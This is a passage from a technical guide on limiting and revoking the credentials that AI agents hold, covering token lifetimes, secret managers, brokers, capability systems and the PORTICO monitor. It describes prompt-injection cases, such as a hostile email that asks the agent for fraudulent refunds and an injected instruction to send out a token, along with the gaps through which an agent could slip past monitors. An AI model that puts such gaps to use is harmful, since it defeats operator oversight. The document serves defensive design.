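The delay depends on either the lifetime of a self-contained token or how long a server caches the response to an introspection request. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular provider.

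If the manager revokes the grant 5 minutes after the issuer creates a self-contained 60-minute token, the assistant can still use the token for 55 minutes, enough for 3,300 requests at one per second. If the manager revokes the grant just after a refresh, the assistant keeps access for almost the full hour. If revocations come at random times, it keeps access for an average of 30 minutes.

If the mail servers use introspection and cache each answer for 60 seconds, then in the worst case a server checks the token just before it is revoked and accepts it for another minute. Access can therefore continue for at most about a minute plus the propagation delay, which is the time the issuer's own servers take to register the revocation. At the same rate, the assistant could make about 60 more requests, plus any it makes during that delay.

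Both settings can be shorter, but there is a tradeoff. The table assumes that one assistant sends one request per second to a single server, or 86,400 requests a day.

| Arrangement | Longest survival, before propagation delay | Extra requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute self-contained token | 60 minutes | 24 refreshes |
| 5-minute self-contained token | 5 minutes | 288 refreshes |
| 1-minute self-contained token | 1 minute | 1,440 refreshes |
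| Introspection, stored for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 1,440 checks |
| Introspection, stored for 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 8,640 checks |
| Introspection before every request | None | 86,400 checks |

The introspection rows leave out the refreshes that those tokens need. Even the load in the last row is modest for one assistant, but an issuer with 10,000 such assistants would handle 10,000 checks a second. Storing each answer for 60 seconds would reduce that to about 167 checks a second, while hourly tokens would require fewer than 3 refreshes a second. If each assistant's requests are spread over ten servers that don't share their stored answers, the 167 checks can rise tenfold.

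A one-minute token and an introspection answer stored for one minute add the same load here and set the same limit on how long revoked access lasts. Introspection is more flexible because the server could use a stored answer when the assistant reads a message and check again before the assistant sends one. If the assistant sends 200 messages a day, that adds at most 200 checks and closes the gap for the action most likely to do harm. Richer allows for this kind of judgement and suggests that highly sensitive services store no answers.

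These figures assume that the manager revoked the refresh token or the whole grant. Otherwise, shortening the access token's lifetime achieves nothing, because the assistant just refreshes it more often. The figures also apply only to OAuth tokens, not to API keys like the one Leon tested.

The issuer chooses a token's lifetime, and the service decides how to check the token. The user rarely controls either, so a firm can only ask about them before connecting an agent. MCP helps little, because it recommends short lifetimes without giving a number and leaves each server to decide how to learn of revocations.

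### Sending revocations to the services

Most introspection checks show no change, so it takes fewer requests for the issuer to notify services when something does change. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that such messages had no standard format. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, has since developed one called Shared Signals. A service subscribes to another company's security events and receives a signed message when, for example, that company revokes a token or disables an account.

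Google's version, Cross-Account Protection, notifies apps of events affecting their users' Google accounts, including revoked tokens, revoked sessions and disabled accounts. If the employee had signed in to a hosted assistant with Google, the hosting company could learn that the firm had disabled the account, then end the employee's session and delete the stored tokens.

A service that accepts self-contained tokens can learn of a revocation from one pushed message instead of making thousands of checks. The service keeps a list of revoked tokens and can drop each entry once the token expires. Revocation takes effect when the message arrives, but if it never arrives, the token works until it expires, so tokens still need short lifetimes.

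The receiving company must also have subscribed and act on the message. Google leaves the response to the app's developer. The small firm's assistant runs on a server that one employee set up, and it probably has no receiver for these messages. Even if it had one, the firm would be relying on the assistant to cut off its own access. Shared Signals is more useful between companies that run proper login systems than for stopping an agent that may have gone wrong.

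### When OAuth is worth choosing

OAuth is a strong choice where a service supports it. The user sees a list of permissions before granting any, and can revoke one application's access without affecting the others. The procedure is standard, so someone who has audited one OAuth grant knows roughly what to look for in the next.

The consent screen often offers less choice than it appears to. In a forum post titled *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation platform n8n reported needing to send mail and use a calendar, but finding that Google also detected requests to read, modify and fully control the mailbox. The user suspected that n8n's handling of Gmail credentials was the cause. One post can't show how common this is, but developers have an incentive to request every scope at the start because it leaves them fewer failures to handle later.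 Google lets users refuse individual scopes, except in apps that a company's administrator has marked as trusted. Those apps get either everything they request or nothing.

Silent refresh is the more serious weakness for agents. After a user approves access once in a browser, an agent can work unwatched for months. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that MCP has no standard way for a server to require a recent sign-in, so the server can't make someone confirm that the agent should still be acting. Google Cloud administrators can require users to log in again after 1 to 24 hours, including for outside apps that use the cloud platform's scope. But Google warns that long-running jobs using a person's credentials will then fail because nobody is there to log in. Firms therefore have to choose between interrupting an agent's work and letting it continue without renewed approval.

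One compromise for small deployments is for a firm to register its own assistant with Google for external users and leave the registration in testing mode. Refresh tokens that grant access to more than basic profile information then expire after seven days. Approving the access again every week is tedious, but if the employee had set up the mail grant this way, it would have ended within a week of the departure without any action by the manager. A separate registration also gives the assistant its own entry in the account's list of connected apps. If installations share a registration, one entry may cover many of them, since Google allows up to 100 refresh tokens per account for each client ID.

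For its next assistant, the firm should use a mailbox it controls and grant only `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`. Those changes would have fixed most of the problems with the mail grant, except the missing limit on recipients, but they would not have restricted the payment key or the cloud API key. Where a service issues only static keys, the firm can't rely on a consent screen, refresh or automatic expiry, so its best protection is to keep the agent from holding the key.

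## Keeping keys out of the agent's reach with secret managers and brokers

The firm's assistant can read its payment key and its cloud API key in plaintext settings files. A secret manager would move the keys out of those files. A broker would make or complete the assistant's requests, so the assistant would never receive the keys.

### What a secret manager does

A secret manager, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, is a server that stores credentials for other programs. It encrypts the credentials, so a stolen backup is useless without the decryption key. Each program logs in under its own identity, an access policy lists the secrets that identity may read, and an access log records each read. The firm could see from the log when the assistant last fetched the payment key, but not how the assistant used it.

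Secret managers can also rotate keys on a schedule. Programs that fetch the key each time they need it get the new value without anyone editing a settings file.

Some secret managers create a credential on demand and attach a lease, a period after which they revoke the credential. Suppose the assistant needs to look up customers' orders in a database. An administrator first gives the secret manager a database account that can create and delete other accounts, and defines a role that can only read the orders table.

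1. At 14:00, the assistant logs in to the secret manager and requests a credential for that role.
2. The secret manager checks its policy, connects to the database and creates an account with a random name and password.
3. It records a 30-minute lease and sends the assistant the name, the password and the lease's ID.
4. The assistant connects to the database and runs its queries. No other program uses this account, so an auditor can match each query in the database's log to the lease.
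5. If the job is running late, the assistant can ask to renew the lease, up to a maximum that the administrator has set.
6. At 14:30, if the assistant hasn't renewed the lease, the secret manager connects to the database again and deletes the account.

The administrator can also revoke the lease early by its ID without affecting any other program, which the firm can't do with its shared payment key.

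The last step can fail if the secret manager can't reach the database, so it helps to set an expiry time on the password in the database as well. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so an open connection may outlast the account.

### Three ways to give an agent a key

In the database example, the agent fetches and holds the password. An attacker who hijacks the agent can copy that password, any other secret the policy lets the agent fetch, and the credential the agent uses to log in to the secret manager. A short lease limits how long a copied password works, but not what the attacker can do with it while it works. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) rates Vault's published pattern for AI agents as offering no protection for the secret once an attacker controls the agent. The paper was comparing Vault's pattern with its own design, but the rating is hard to dispute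 because the agent receives the password. Auth0 makes a similar point about OpenClaw, where a malicious skill gets the same access as every other skill even if the owner uses a secret manager.

Alternatively, the runtime, the software that starts the agent, can fetch the secret and place it in the agent's environment. The agent then needs no login to the secret manager, so someone who hijacks the agent can't use that login to fetch more secrets, but they can still copy every value in the environment. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that an agent started from a user's ordinary command line inherits the keys stored there, as do the commands the agent runs. A malicious package the agent installs could therefore read a cloud key the agent never used.

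With a broker, the agent gets a placeholder instead of the key. The agent sends a request containing the placeholder, and the broker substitutes the real key before forwarding the request to the service. A hijacker can copy the placeholder, but the service won't accept it. The hijacker can still make the agent send any request that the broker will complete. If the firm's payment key were behind a broker that checked only the destination, a hijacked assistant could issue fraudulent refunds.

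A broker also doesn't stop an agent from obtaining new credentials. If the firm had put its cloud API key behind one, the assistant could still have asked the cloud provider for the research token and read it in the reply. To prevent this, the firm would have needed to remove the key's permission to create credentials or have the broker block those requests.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can copy | What it can still misuse | After the operator disconnects the agent |
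|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches the secret | Every secret its policy allows, plus its login to the secret manager | Everything those secrets permit, from any machine that can reach the service | Copies work until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Runtime places it in the environment | Every secret in the environment | Everything those secrets permit, from any machine that can reach the service | Copies work until they expire or someone revokes them |
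| Broker adds it to the request | The placeholder, and any new credential in a reply | Any request the broker will complete | Access through the broker ends, but new credentials still work |

### OpenShell and NemoClaw

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in an isolated sandbox and stores their credentials in a gateway outside it. A proxy handles the sandbox's outgoing requests. NVIDIA's NemoClaw software sets up agents in OpenShell.

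NVIDIA's descriptions of key handling seem to conflict. In March, *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) stated that the agent receives credentials as environment variables, while the gateway adds the key to model calls. In June, *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) described a plaintext file protected only by file permissions. A day later, *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026) stated that the model key never enters the sandbox.

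The current documentation resolves most of this. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the sandbox's environment variables contain placeholders, and the proxy substitutes the real values. The plaintext file was on the host machine, outside the sandbox, and NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* explains that NemoClaw now registers new keys with the gateway instead. That page still recommends environment variables for short-lived automation, but these are on the operator's machine, where NemoClaw's commands read them.

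| Credential | What the sandbox contains | How the real value reaches the service |
|---|---|---|
| Model key, for calls sent to `inference.local` | No real key | OpenShell removes any credential the agent sent and adds the real one |
| Static key for another service, such as GitHub | Placeholder in an environment variable | The proxy substitutes it |
| OAuth access token that the gateway renews | Placeholder | The proxy substitutes it; the refresh token stays outside the sandbox |
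| Temporary AWS credentials | Placeholders | The proxy signs the request with them |

The AWS credentials resemble the leased database password. The gateway requests a short-lived set from Amazon and keeps the longer-lived credentials it used to make the request.

The proxy substitutes a static key only if the network policy allows the agent's program to contact the destination and the key's own list of endpoints includes it. If the agent follows an injected instruction to send its GitHub token to `uploads.example.com`, the proxy rejects the request, even if the network policy allows that site. But the agent can still use the token at GitHub, so an attacker could have the agent publish private code there.

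The proxy can substitute keys only in traffic it can read as HTTP, the protocol of the web. It doesn't rewrite cookies, and it rewrites request bodies only for endpoints where the operator has turned this on. Most databases use other protocols, so an agent in OpenShell would still have to hold the leased database password.

Upgrading NemoClaw may not remove the old plaintext file, `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`, from the host. NemoClaw deletes only the entries it has verified as moved to the gateway and leaves any it doesn't recognise, so an inventory should include this file.

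### OpenClaw's egress proxy

OpenClaw has a similar proxy, which is off by default. To use it, the owner saves a key as a protected entry in the secret store, lists the exact hosts that may receive the key, turns on the proxy and restarts the gateway.

1. OpenClaw gives the command a placeholder, the proxy's address and a random password for that process.
2. The command sends its request to the proxy, with the placeholder where the key would go.
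3. The proxy checks the password and confirms that `api.openai.com` is on the key's list of hosts.
4. The proxy substitutes the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

When a command ends or the owner cancels it, OpenClaw revokes that command's access to the proxy and closes its connections, but other commands keep their access. A background command can continue after the agent has finished its turn, and it keeps the key and host list it started with. To cut off access at once, the owner has to both delete the key from the store and stop the command.

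The proxy covers only commands that the gateway runs itself. Commands in OpenClaw's own sandboxes or on remote machines normally get neither the proxy settings nor the placeholders, so owners who isolate their agents this way can't use the proxy for ordinary commands. The proxy also doesn't substitute keys inside WebSocket messages, which some chat services use for logging in. Such a service would receive the placeholder and refuse the login, which might tempt the owner to give the agent the real token.

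A command can ignore the proxy settings and connect to the internet directly. The placeholder is useless on a direct connection, but the command can still send private files to any site it can reach. OpenClaw also warns that the proxy can't stop an approved site from repeating the key in its reply, so owners should approve only sites they trust not to do this.

### Approving operations instead of handing over keys

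These proxies mainly check where a request is going, but two research designs also check what the agent is trying to do. Zhou and Zhang classify both designs as credential separation, which protects a credential only if every use of it goes through the intermediary. A second copy of the key in a settings file would defeat either design.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) puts a permission checker between the agent and services such as Gmail. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. MiniScope works out the narrowest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any not yet granted. The agent then gets a session token to attach to each call. If the session's permissions cover the call, MiniScope forwards it with the user's real credential.

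The narrowest set of scopes can be hard to find because several scopes can permit the same call, as is true for 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. Suppose a plan needs methods A and B. One scope permits A and two other methods, for a weight of 3, and another permits B and three others, for a weight of 4. A third scope permits both A and B and three others, for a weight of 5. Choosing the narrowest scope for each method separately would give a total weight of 7, so MiniScope chooses the third scope.

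The user can allow a permission once, for the session or always. MiniScope discards session permissions when the session ends, so scopes don't accumulate as they can under MCP. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deletion needs a broader permission, so MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse. But if the agent already has permission to send mail, MiniScope won't stop an injected instruction from changing the recipient.

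Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications. MiniScope added between 1% and 7% to the agent's running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the narrowest set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people may start approving requests without reading them, which a simulation can't measure.

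SUDP, the design by Yu and colleagues, can tie an approval to one exact operation, such as a €40 refund that the firm's assistant wants to make for a particular order.

1. The assistant proposes the operation, including the order, the amount, an expiry time and the number of times it may run.
2. The custodian, which stores the payment key in encrypted form, adds a random single-use value and sends the proposal to the user's device.
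3. The device displays the operation. The user approves it with a passkey, a login key kept on a phone or security key.
4. The passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where o is the operation, r is the random value, H is a hash function and ‖ joins the parts together. The label marks the signature as an approval for this protocol. The passkey also produces the value that the custodian needs to decrypt the payment key.
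5. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received and checks the signature. If anyone has changed €40 to €400, the check fails.
6. The custodian decrypts the key, makes the refund and returns only the result to the assistant.

A hijacked assistant can propose a fraudulent refund but can't make one unless the user approves it. Stealing the custodian's disk doesn't reveal the payment key, because decrypting the key requires the passkey.

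Approving every operation would be tedious for a user whose assistant reads mail all day, so the user can also sign a standing grant that lets the agent repeat an operation without limit until the grant expires. The custodian then has to keep the decryption value until that time, and a hijacked agent can use the grant without asking the user again.

In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a request. They simulated the passkey in software and left out the time a person needs to read and approve an operation, which is likely to account for most of the delay. They leave measuring that time and machine-checking their security proofs to future work. The design can't protect users who approve a harmful request. Because the custodian decrypts its whole store for each operation, an attacker who controls the custodian at that moment can copy every secret, unless special hardware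 protects its memory.

### When one server holds every key

Every broker has this last problem in some form, because it replaces many scattered keys with one valuable target. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects programs to more than 100 model providers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone with a low-privilege account could combine three flaws to become an administrator and run code on the server. The intruder could then take every provider key stored there and read every prompt and response passing through. LiteLLM's developers released a full set of fixes on May 2.

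Some operators had left the gateway open through misconfiguration alone. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways in February 2026. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key printed in LiteLLM's setup guides, and 191 of those 294 required no authentication. On versions before 1.82.0, anyone with that key could take over the software's container with one request. The scan did not cover gateways inside company networks, where the rate may differ.

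Updating promptly is good advice, but users who updated LiteLLM past 1.82.0 to close the earlier vulnerability could have installed a malicious release. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes two such releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole cloud credentials and other keys.

After a break-in, the operator has to check every credential and service the gateway could reach, as eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises. The operator should therefore keep a list of those credentials, and a way to log in to each issuer, somewhere other than the gateway. Separate brokers for payments and model calls would also limit how many keys one break-in exposes.

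### Token managers run by agent platforms

Many agent developers leave this work to an agent platform, whose token manager takes users through the OAuth approval, stores the tokens and renews them. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, describes a common version in which the agent stores only a connection ID. This ID is not secret and points to a token for one user, one agent and one tool. The agent presents it to the token manager with the developer's API key.

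Some token managers give the agent the OAuth token, so a hijacked agent can copy it. Others act as brokers and attach the token to the agent's request themselves. "Managed authentication" could describe either kind, so the operator should find out which one a platform uses.

Splitting the work between agent and platform also brought back attacks that OAuth's designers had already dealt with. In ordinary OAuth, the agent's server checks that the person who finishes an approval is the one who started it. A token manager may match an approval to a connection without identifying the person using the browser. This allows a form of session fixation, in which an attacker starts a connection under their own account and sends the approval link to a victim. If the victim approves, the token manager stores the victim's token under the attacker's connection.

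Luo and colleagues also describe "confused deputy" attacks, which trick a program into using its authority for the wrong party. These attacks can cross boundaries between users, between agents or between tools. They found vulnerable products at several vendors, including Microsoft, and warned that attackers could take over a user's account at a connected tool without explicit consent. The standards don't cover the split between agent and token manager, so each platform has designed its own, and one platform's fix may not help another.

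Someone auditing a hosted agent should check both the platform's list of connections and each issuer's list of connected apps. Deleting an agent might leave its connections in place, so revoking the grant at the issuer is the safer way to end them.

### When an agent might as well keep the key

Letting the agent keep its keys is much simpler than using a broker. A broker that reads encrypted traffic needs its own security certificate, and every program the agent runs has to trust it. For the Hermes agent, Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* lists six environment variables that direct common programs to the proxy and its certificate, plus an extra setting for Node.js that still leaves a gap. If OpenClaw's proxy process fails, requests that need protected keys stop until someone restarts the gateway. For a model key with a low spending limit, a broker may be more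 trouble than a leak. Letting the agent keep a payment key is harder to justify, because a thief can issue refunds before anyone notices.

A broker also protects less on a single-user machine than its design suggests. OpenClaw keeps its secret store in an ordinary database file that only the owner's account can open, but an agent that runs commands under that account may be able to open it too. According to the project's documentation, neither its proxy nor Hermes's replaces isolating the agent's processes and network. Still, a broker on the same machine can prevent accidental leaks. If Kirk and Daly's agent had held only placeholders, it would have typed useless strings into the pie shop's form.

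Agents that work offline have a better reason to keep a credential. An agent that controls equipment on a local network can't fetch a new password from a remote secret manager when the internet connection fails. A broker on the same network would solve this, or the agent could hold a lease long enough to cover a typical outage. With the longer lease, though, a copied password could keep working for that whole period if the secret manager can't reach the equipment to revoke it.

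Some services don't work with brokers. These include databases, as well as apps that accept only one particular security certificate and therefore reject the broker's. The agent has to hold a credential for these services, but it can be a leased password or a key for a separate account with few permissions instead of the employee's own login.

For its next assistant, the firm should create a separate payment key that can only issue refunds, and put it behind a broker that holds large refunds for a person to approve. The cloud API key should also go behind a broker and should not have permission to create credentials. The assistant can lease its database password. The firm could then disconnect the assistant without breaking the billing script. But if several agents share one brokered key, revoking it at the issuer stops all of them. The firm can withdraw a single agent's permission only if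 the broker keeps a separate record for each agent.

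## Making each permission separately revocable with capabilities

Giving each agent its own record in a broker is similar to using capabilities, an older idea from operating systems. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. With the right setup, a grantor can disable one capability without affecting any other, even one for the same resource.

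### Access lists and ambient authority

Most services control access with lists. An access list belongs to a resource and names the users who may use it, whereas a capability belongs to the program that uses the resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares the two using a table of users and files. An access list is one column, showing everyone who may open a file, and a program's capabilities are one row, showing everything it may open. Lists and capabilities can record the same permissions, but the paper argues that they behave differently once those permissions change.

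With an access list, a program requests a file by name, and the system separately checks whether the program's user may open it. Someone has to keep the list current, so in practice it lists user accounts rather than individual running programs. An assistant that runs under an employee's account therefore gets all of that employee's permissions. In a capability system, each running program can have its own set of permissions.

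Ambient authority is permission that a program has merely because it runs under a particular user's account. A Unix program opens a file by giving its name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account. The program doesn't choose which permission to use. Miller and colleagues compare this to doors without keys that open by themselves for anyone allowed through.

### From Hardy's compiler to a hostile email

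The "confused deputy" attacks that Luo and colleagues found in token managers take their name from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described the accident in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years after it happened.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used and save these records in a file there called STAT, so they let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, BILL, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the compiler wrote over the company's billing records.

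The user had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did. It had authority from both Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which to use for each file.

The obvious repairs didn't work. Having the compiler refuse every file name in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory, while refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

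In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who couldn't write to BILL would not have had a capability for writing to it, and so could not have passed one to the compiler.

The firm's assistant is in the compiler's position when it reads a hostile email while holding the payment key. Suppose a stranger writes that orders 4471 to 4490 arrived broken and asks for refunds. If the assistant complies, it sends the stranger's order numbers with the firm's key, and the payment company accepts them because the key can refund any order.

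Whenever it opens a dispute, the firm's order system could instead create a capability that allows a refund of only that order, up to its price. The assistant would get this capability and no payment key. An email could then list twenty order numbers without giving the assistant any right to refund them. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents because of Hardy's problem.

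Miller and colleagues warn that capabilities make confusion avoidable but don't rule it out. A program that tries every capability it has until one works can still be tricked. An assistant with twenty open disputes might follow an instruction in an email about one dispute and use the refund capability from another. It would be safer to start a separate run for each dispute, with only that dispute's capability. Even then, a dishonest customer could talk the assistant into refunding their own order.

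### Taking a capability back

A capability is hard to take back because its holder can copy it and pass it on. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considered a program A that gives program B a capability for a resource and later trusts B less. Program A can send B a weaker capability, but B can keep the old one.

Redell rejected several remedies. Searching B's memory for the capability works only if A controls B, and it misses copies that B gave to others. Forbidding copies would make the capability almost useless, because B couldn't pass it to a program that helps with the work. The resource's owner could change its internal ID, but that would invalidate every capability for the resource. Revoking the firm's shared payment key has the same drawback.

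The solution is to give B a reference to something that stands in between. Miller and colleagues describe a version with two linked objects, a forwarder and a revoker. For the firm's refund service, it would work like this:

1. The manager's software creates a forwarder and a revoker. It gives the assistant the forwarder and keeps the revoker.
2. The assistant sends its refund requests to the forwarder, which passes them to the refund service.
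3. To end the access, the manager tells the revoker to stop. The revoker drops its reference to the refund service.
4. The assistant still has the forwarder, but requests sent to it no longer reach anything.

If the assistant has given the forwarder to a sub-agent, the sub-agent loses access too, because it never had a direct reference to the service. The manager doesn't need to know how many copies exist or who has them. The billing script keeps working because it has its own forwarder.

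In Redell's design, anyone who passes on a capability can add another link that lets them later revoke the access they gave. A request goes through every link and succeeds only if all of them permit the operation. For example, if the firm's link permits lookups and refunds and the assistant's link permits only lookups, the sub-agent can only look up orders. If the firm later removes lookups from its own link, both the assistant and the sub-agent lose them.

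Each link takes up storage and slows every request, and a badly written program could create a circular chain. Redell therefore proposed building revocation into the operating system instead of leaving programs to assemble the links. According to Miller and colleagues, the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay by storing each chain's destination.

Forwarders let the manager end access without a list of who has it, but they don't produce that list. Gligor's *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities* proposed that the operating system keep a graph of who copied each capability, stored where programs can't reach it. An auditor would need a similar record to find out who could issue refunds last month.

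### Membranes

Disabling a forwarder blocks access through it, but doesn't revoke any direct references the assistant obtained by using it. For example, if the assistant opens a customer folder through a forwarder and the folder returns a direct reference to a file inside, the assistant can still use the file after the forwarder is disabled.

A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every reference that crosses it in a new forwarder, with one control that disables them all. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) gave an influential description of the pattern. Terse Systems' *Confining Capabilities* lists "uncooperative revocation" as the pattern's most common use, which suits an agent that an attacker may have hijacked. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer's *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) gives machine-checked specifications for membranes and for simple forwarders,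 which it calls caretakers. The proofs don't cover any particular agent software, which could still implement the pattern badly.

A membrane could have let the manager disable the firm's research token together with the cloud API key that the assistant used to create it. The assistant would have received a wrapped reference to the new token. But cloud providers return new tokens as text, so the membrane would have to detect each one in the reply and replace it with a placeholder. Any token the membrane missed would reach the assistant unwrapped.

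### How seL4 revokes a capability

Some systems, such as seL4, can delete the capabilities themselves. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on the machine. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and researchers have proved mathematically that the code behaves as specified. The kernel keeps each capability in a numbered slot, and a program uses a capability by giving the kernel its slot number. If a program leaks a slot number, other programs can't use it to gain access, because the number refers only to the first program's own slots.

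When a program copies a capability or makes a weaker version of it, the kernel records the new one beneath the original in a tree. The revoke operation deletes every capability beneath a chosen one but leaves the chosen one in place. A server that has shared an object with ten clients can therefore regain sole control of it in one operation.

Most original capabilities can have only one level of copies beneath them. If the owner gives the assistant a copy and the assistant copies it to a sub-agent, the kernel places both copies side by side under the owner's original. The owner can revoke both, but the assistant can't use revoke to take back the sub-agent's copy, which Redell's links would allow.

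Revocation can also stop partway if it deletes the program carrying it out or the storage that contains the capability named in the request. According to seL4's manual, developers should design their systems so that neither can happen. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't be the only one able to revoke its own access.

### The claim that capabilities can't be revoked

Researchers went on describing capabilities as irrevocable despite Redell's work. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell that called revocation "infeasible" on the grounds that only the holder can remove a capability and that the capability alone is enough to get access. Both premises hold for the systems that Miller and colleagues discuss.

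They reply that the grantor can choose what the capability refers to. The assistant keeps its reference to the forwarder, so literally nobody has revoked the capability, but the reference no longer leads to the refund service. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the mistake to analyses that considered only which programs held references to which objects. Such an analysis leaves out what the objects do, so a forwarder that has stopped forwarding looks the same as one that still works.

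Miller and colleagues accept that the claim is true of one kind of capability, which works like a metal key. Anyone can copy the key and give it to anyone else, and nothing stands between the key and the lock.

In a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth. That is too harsh on revocation, which KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 all support in working code. But each of those systems runs on a machine where one kernel handles every request, while the firm's assistant gets its credentials as strings of text from four issuers that share no kernel.

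### Why an API key makes a poor capability

As a bearer credential, an API key behaves like the metal key. It lacks most of what makes a capability safe to hand out.

| | Capability behind a forwarder | Typical API key |
|---|---|---|
| How a holder passes it on | Through a channel the system controls | As text, by any route |
| What it names | One resource | An account; the request names the resource separately |
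| Who holds it | One program or task | Often several programs |
| How to end one holder's access | Disable that holder's forwarder | Revoke the key for every holder |

Miller and colleagues point out that a system can't keep permissions from spreading if it can't distinguish passing a permission from passing data. An agent that can send email can send an API key, and the mail server handles the key like any other text. The second row of the table explains the refund attack, in which the firm supplied the key and the stranger supplied the order numbers.

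The firm can get some of the benefits of capabilities without waiting for its issuers to support them, because a broker that keeps a separate record for each agent in effect gives each agent its own forwarder. Some token formats, such as Macaroons, also let a holder narrow what a token permits before passing it on.

### PORTICO: permissions that end with the subtask

Even a narrow, revocable permission lasts too long if nobody remembers to revoke it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this for coding agents with PORTICO, which grants a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. PORTICO sits between the model and its tools and checks each request before it runs.

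Someone first writes a task contract. In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `api.py` into `serialization.py`. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end a permission granted on request, and what it may never touch.

1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
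2. It tries to read a note about packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates a grant and shows the agent new handles on its next turn.
4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles.
6. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens.

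Each handle is a capability for one kind of operation on one resource during one grant. The agent may remember a file's name after the grant ends, but the name doesn't give it access.

PORTICO decides that a subtask has ended based only on a test that it ran itself, a signal from the workflow software, or an order from an authenticated person. If the agent writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the statement but doesn't act on it. The agent also can't reopen a closed grant by asking again unless one of these trusted sources starts a new phase or approves the access.

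To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system with the same starting permissions and the same grants at the same turns, but without closure. Most of the tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model.

| Test | PORTICO | Same system without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| File reread after closure | Allowed in 0 of 10 | Allowed in 10 of 10 |
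| Scripted write with an old handle | Succeeded in 0 of 6 | Succeeded in 6 of 6 |
| Live model told to reuse an old handle | Succeeded in 0 of 6 | Succeeded in 6 of 6 |

The live tests included changes to files and to a code repository's settings, as well as connections to outside servers. In every test, the model had already used the handle legitimately.

These samples are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. The design also nearly guarantees the perfect split, since a system that never closes a grant will accept the old handle. The tests confirm that closure works as intended and that it didn't prevent the agent from finishing those ten runs. They don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission unprompted.

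Closure did prevent agents from finishing some tasks. In an additional set of 42 combinations of real code projects and models, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models didn't request a new grant when they needed one. Users are more likely to notice an unfinished task than a forgotten permission. Still, a firm may be tempted to turn closure off if it loses a quarter of its completed tasks.

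Removing expired handles from the agent's view may matter less than rejecting them. Santos-Grueiro also tested a version that enforced the same rules but kept showing the agent a broad menu of actions. This version let no forbidden action through. The broad menu led to more blocked attempts than PORTICO's narrow one in one set of tests (84 versus 67) but fewer in another (39 versus 48).

PORTICO's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means every action the agent takes must pass through the monitor. If the agent can open a command line that PORTICO doesn't check, it can still read the file after closure. The guarantees also depend on a correct tool catalogue, the table that records which resources each command touches and what effects it has. If the catalogue lists a command as read-only when it can also write, PORTICO will approve the write. The test system handled one request at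 a time. A system that runs several at once must check each handle again just before the action takes effect, or a request approved before closure could finish after it.

The contract also has to be correct. In one check, Santos-Grueiro added the forbidden packaging note to the list of files the agent could request, and PORTICO allowed the violation. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

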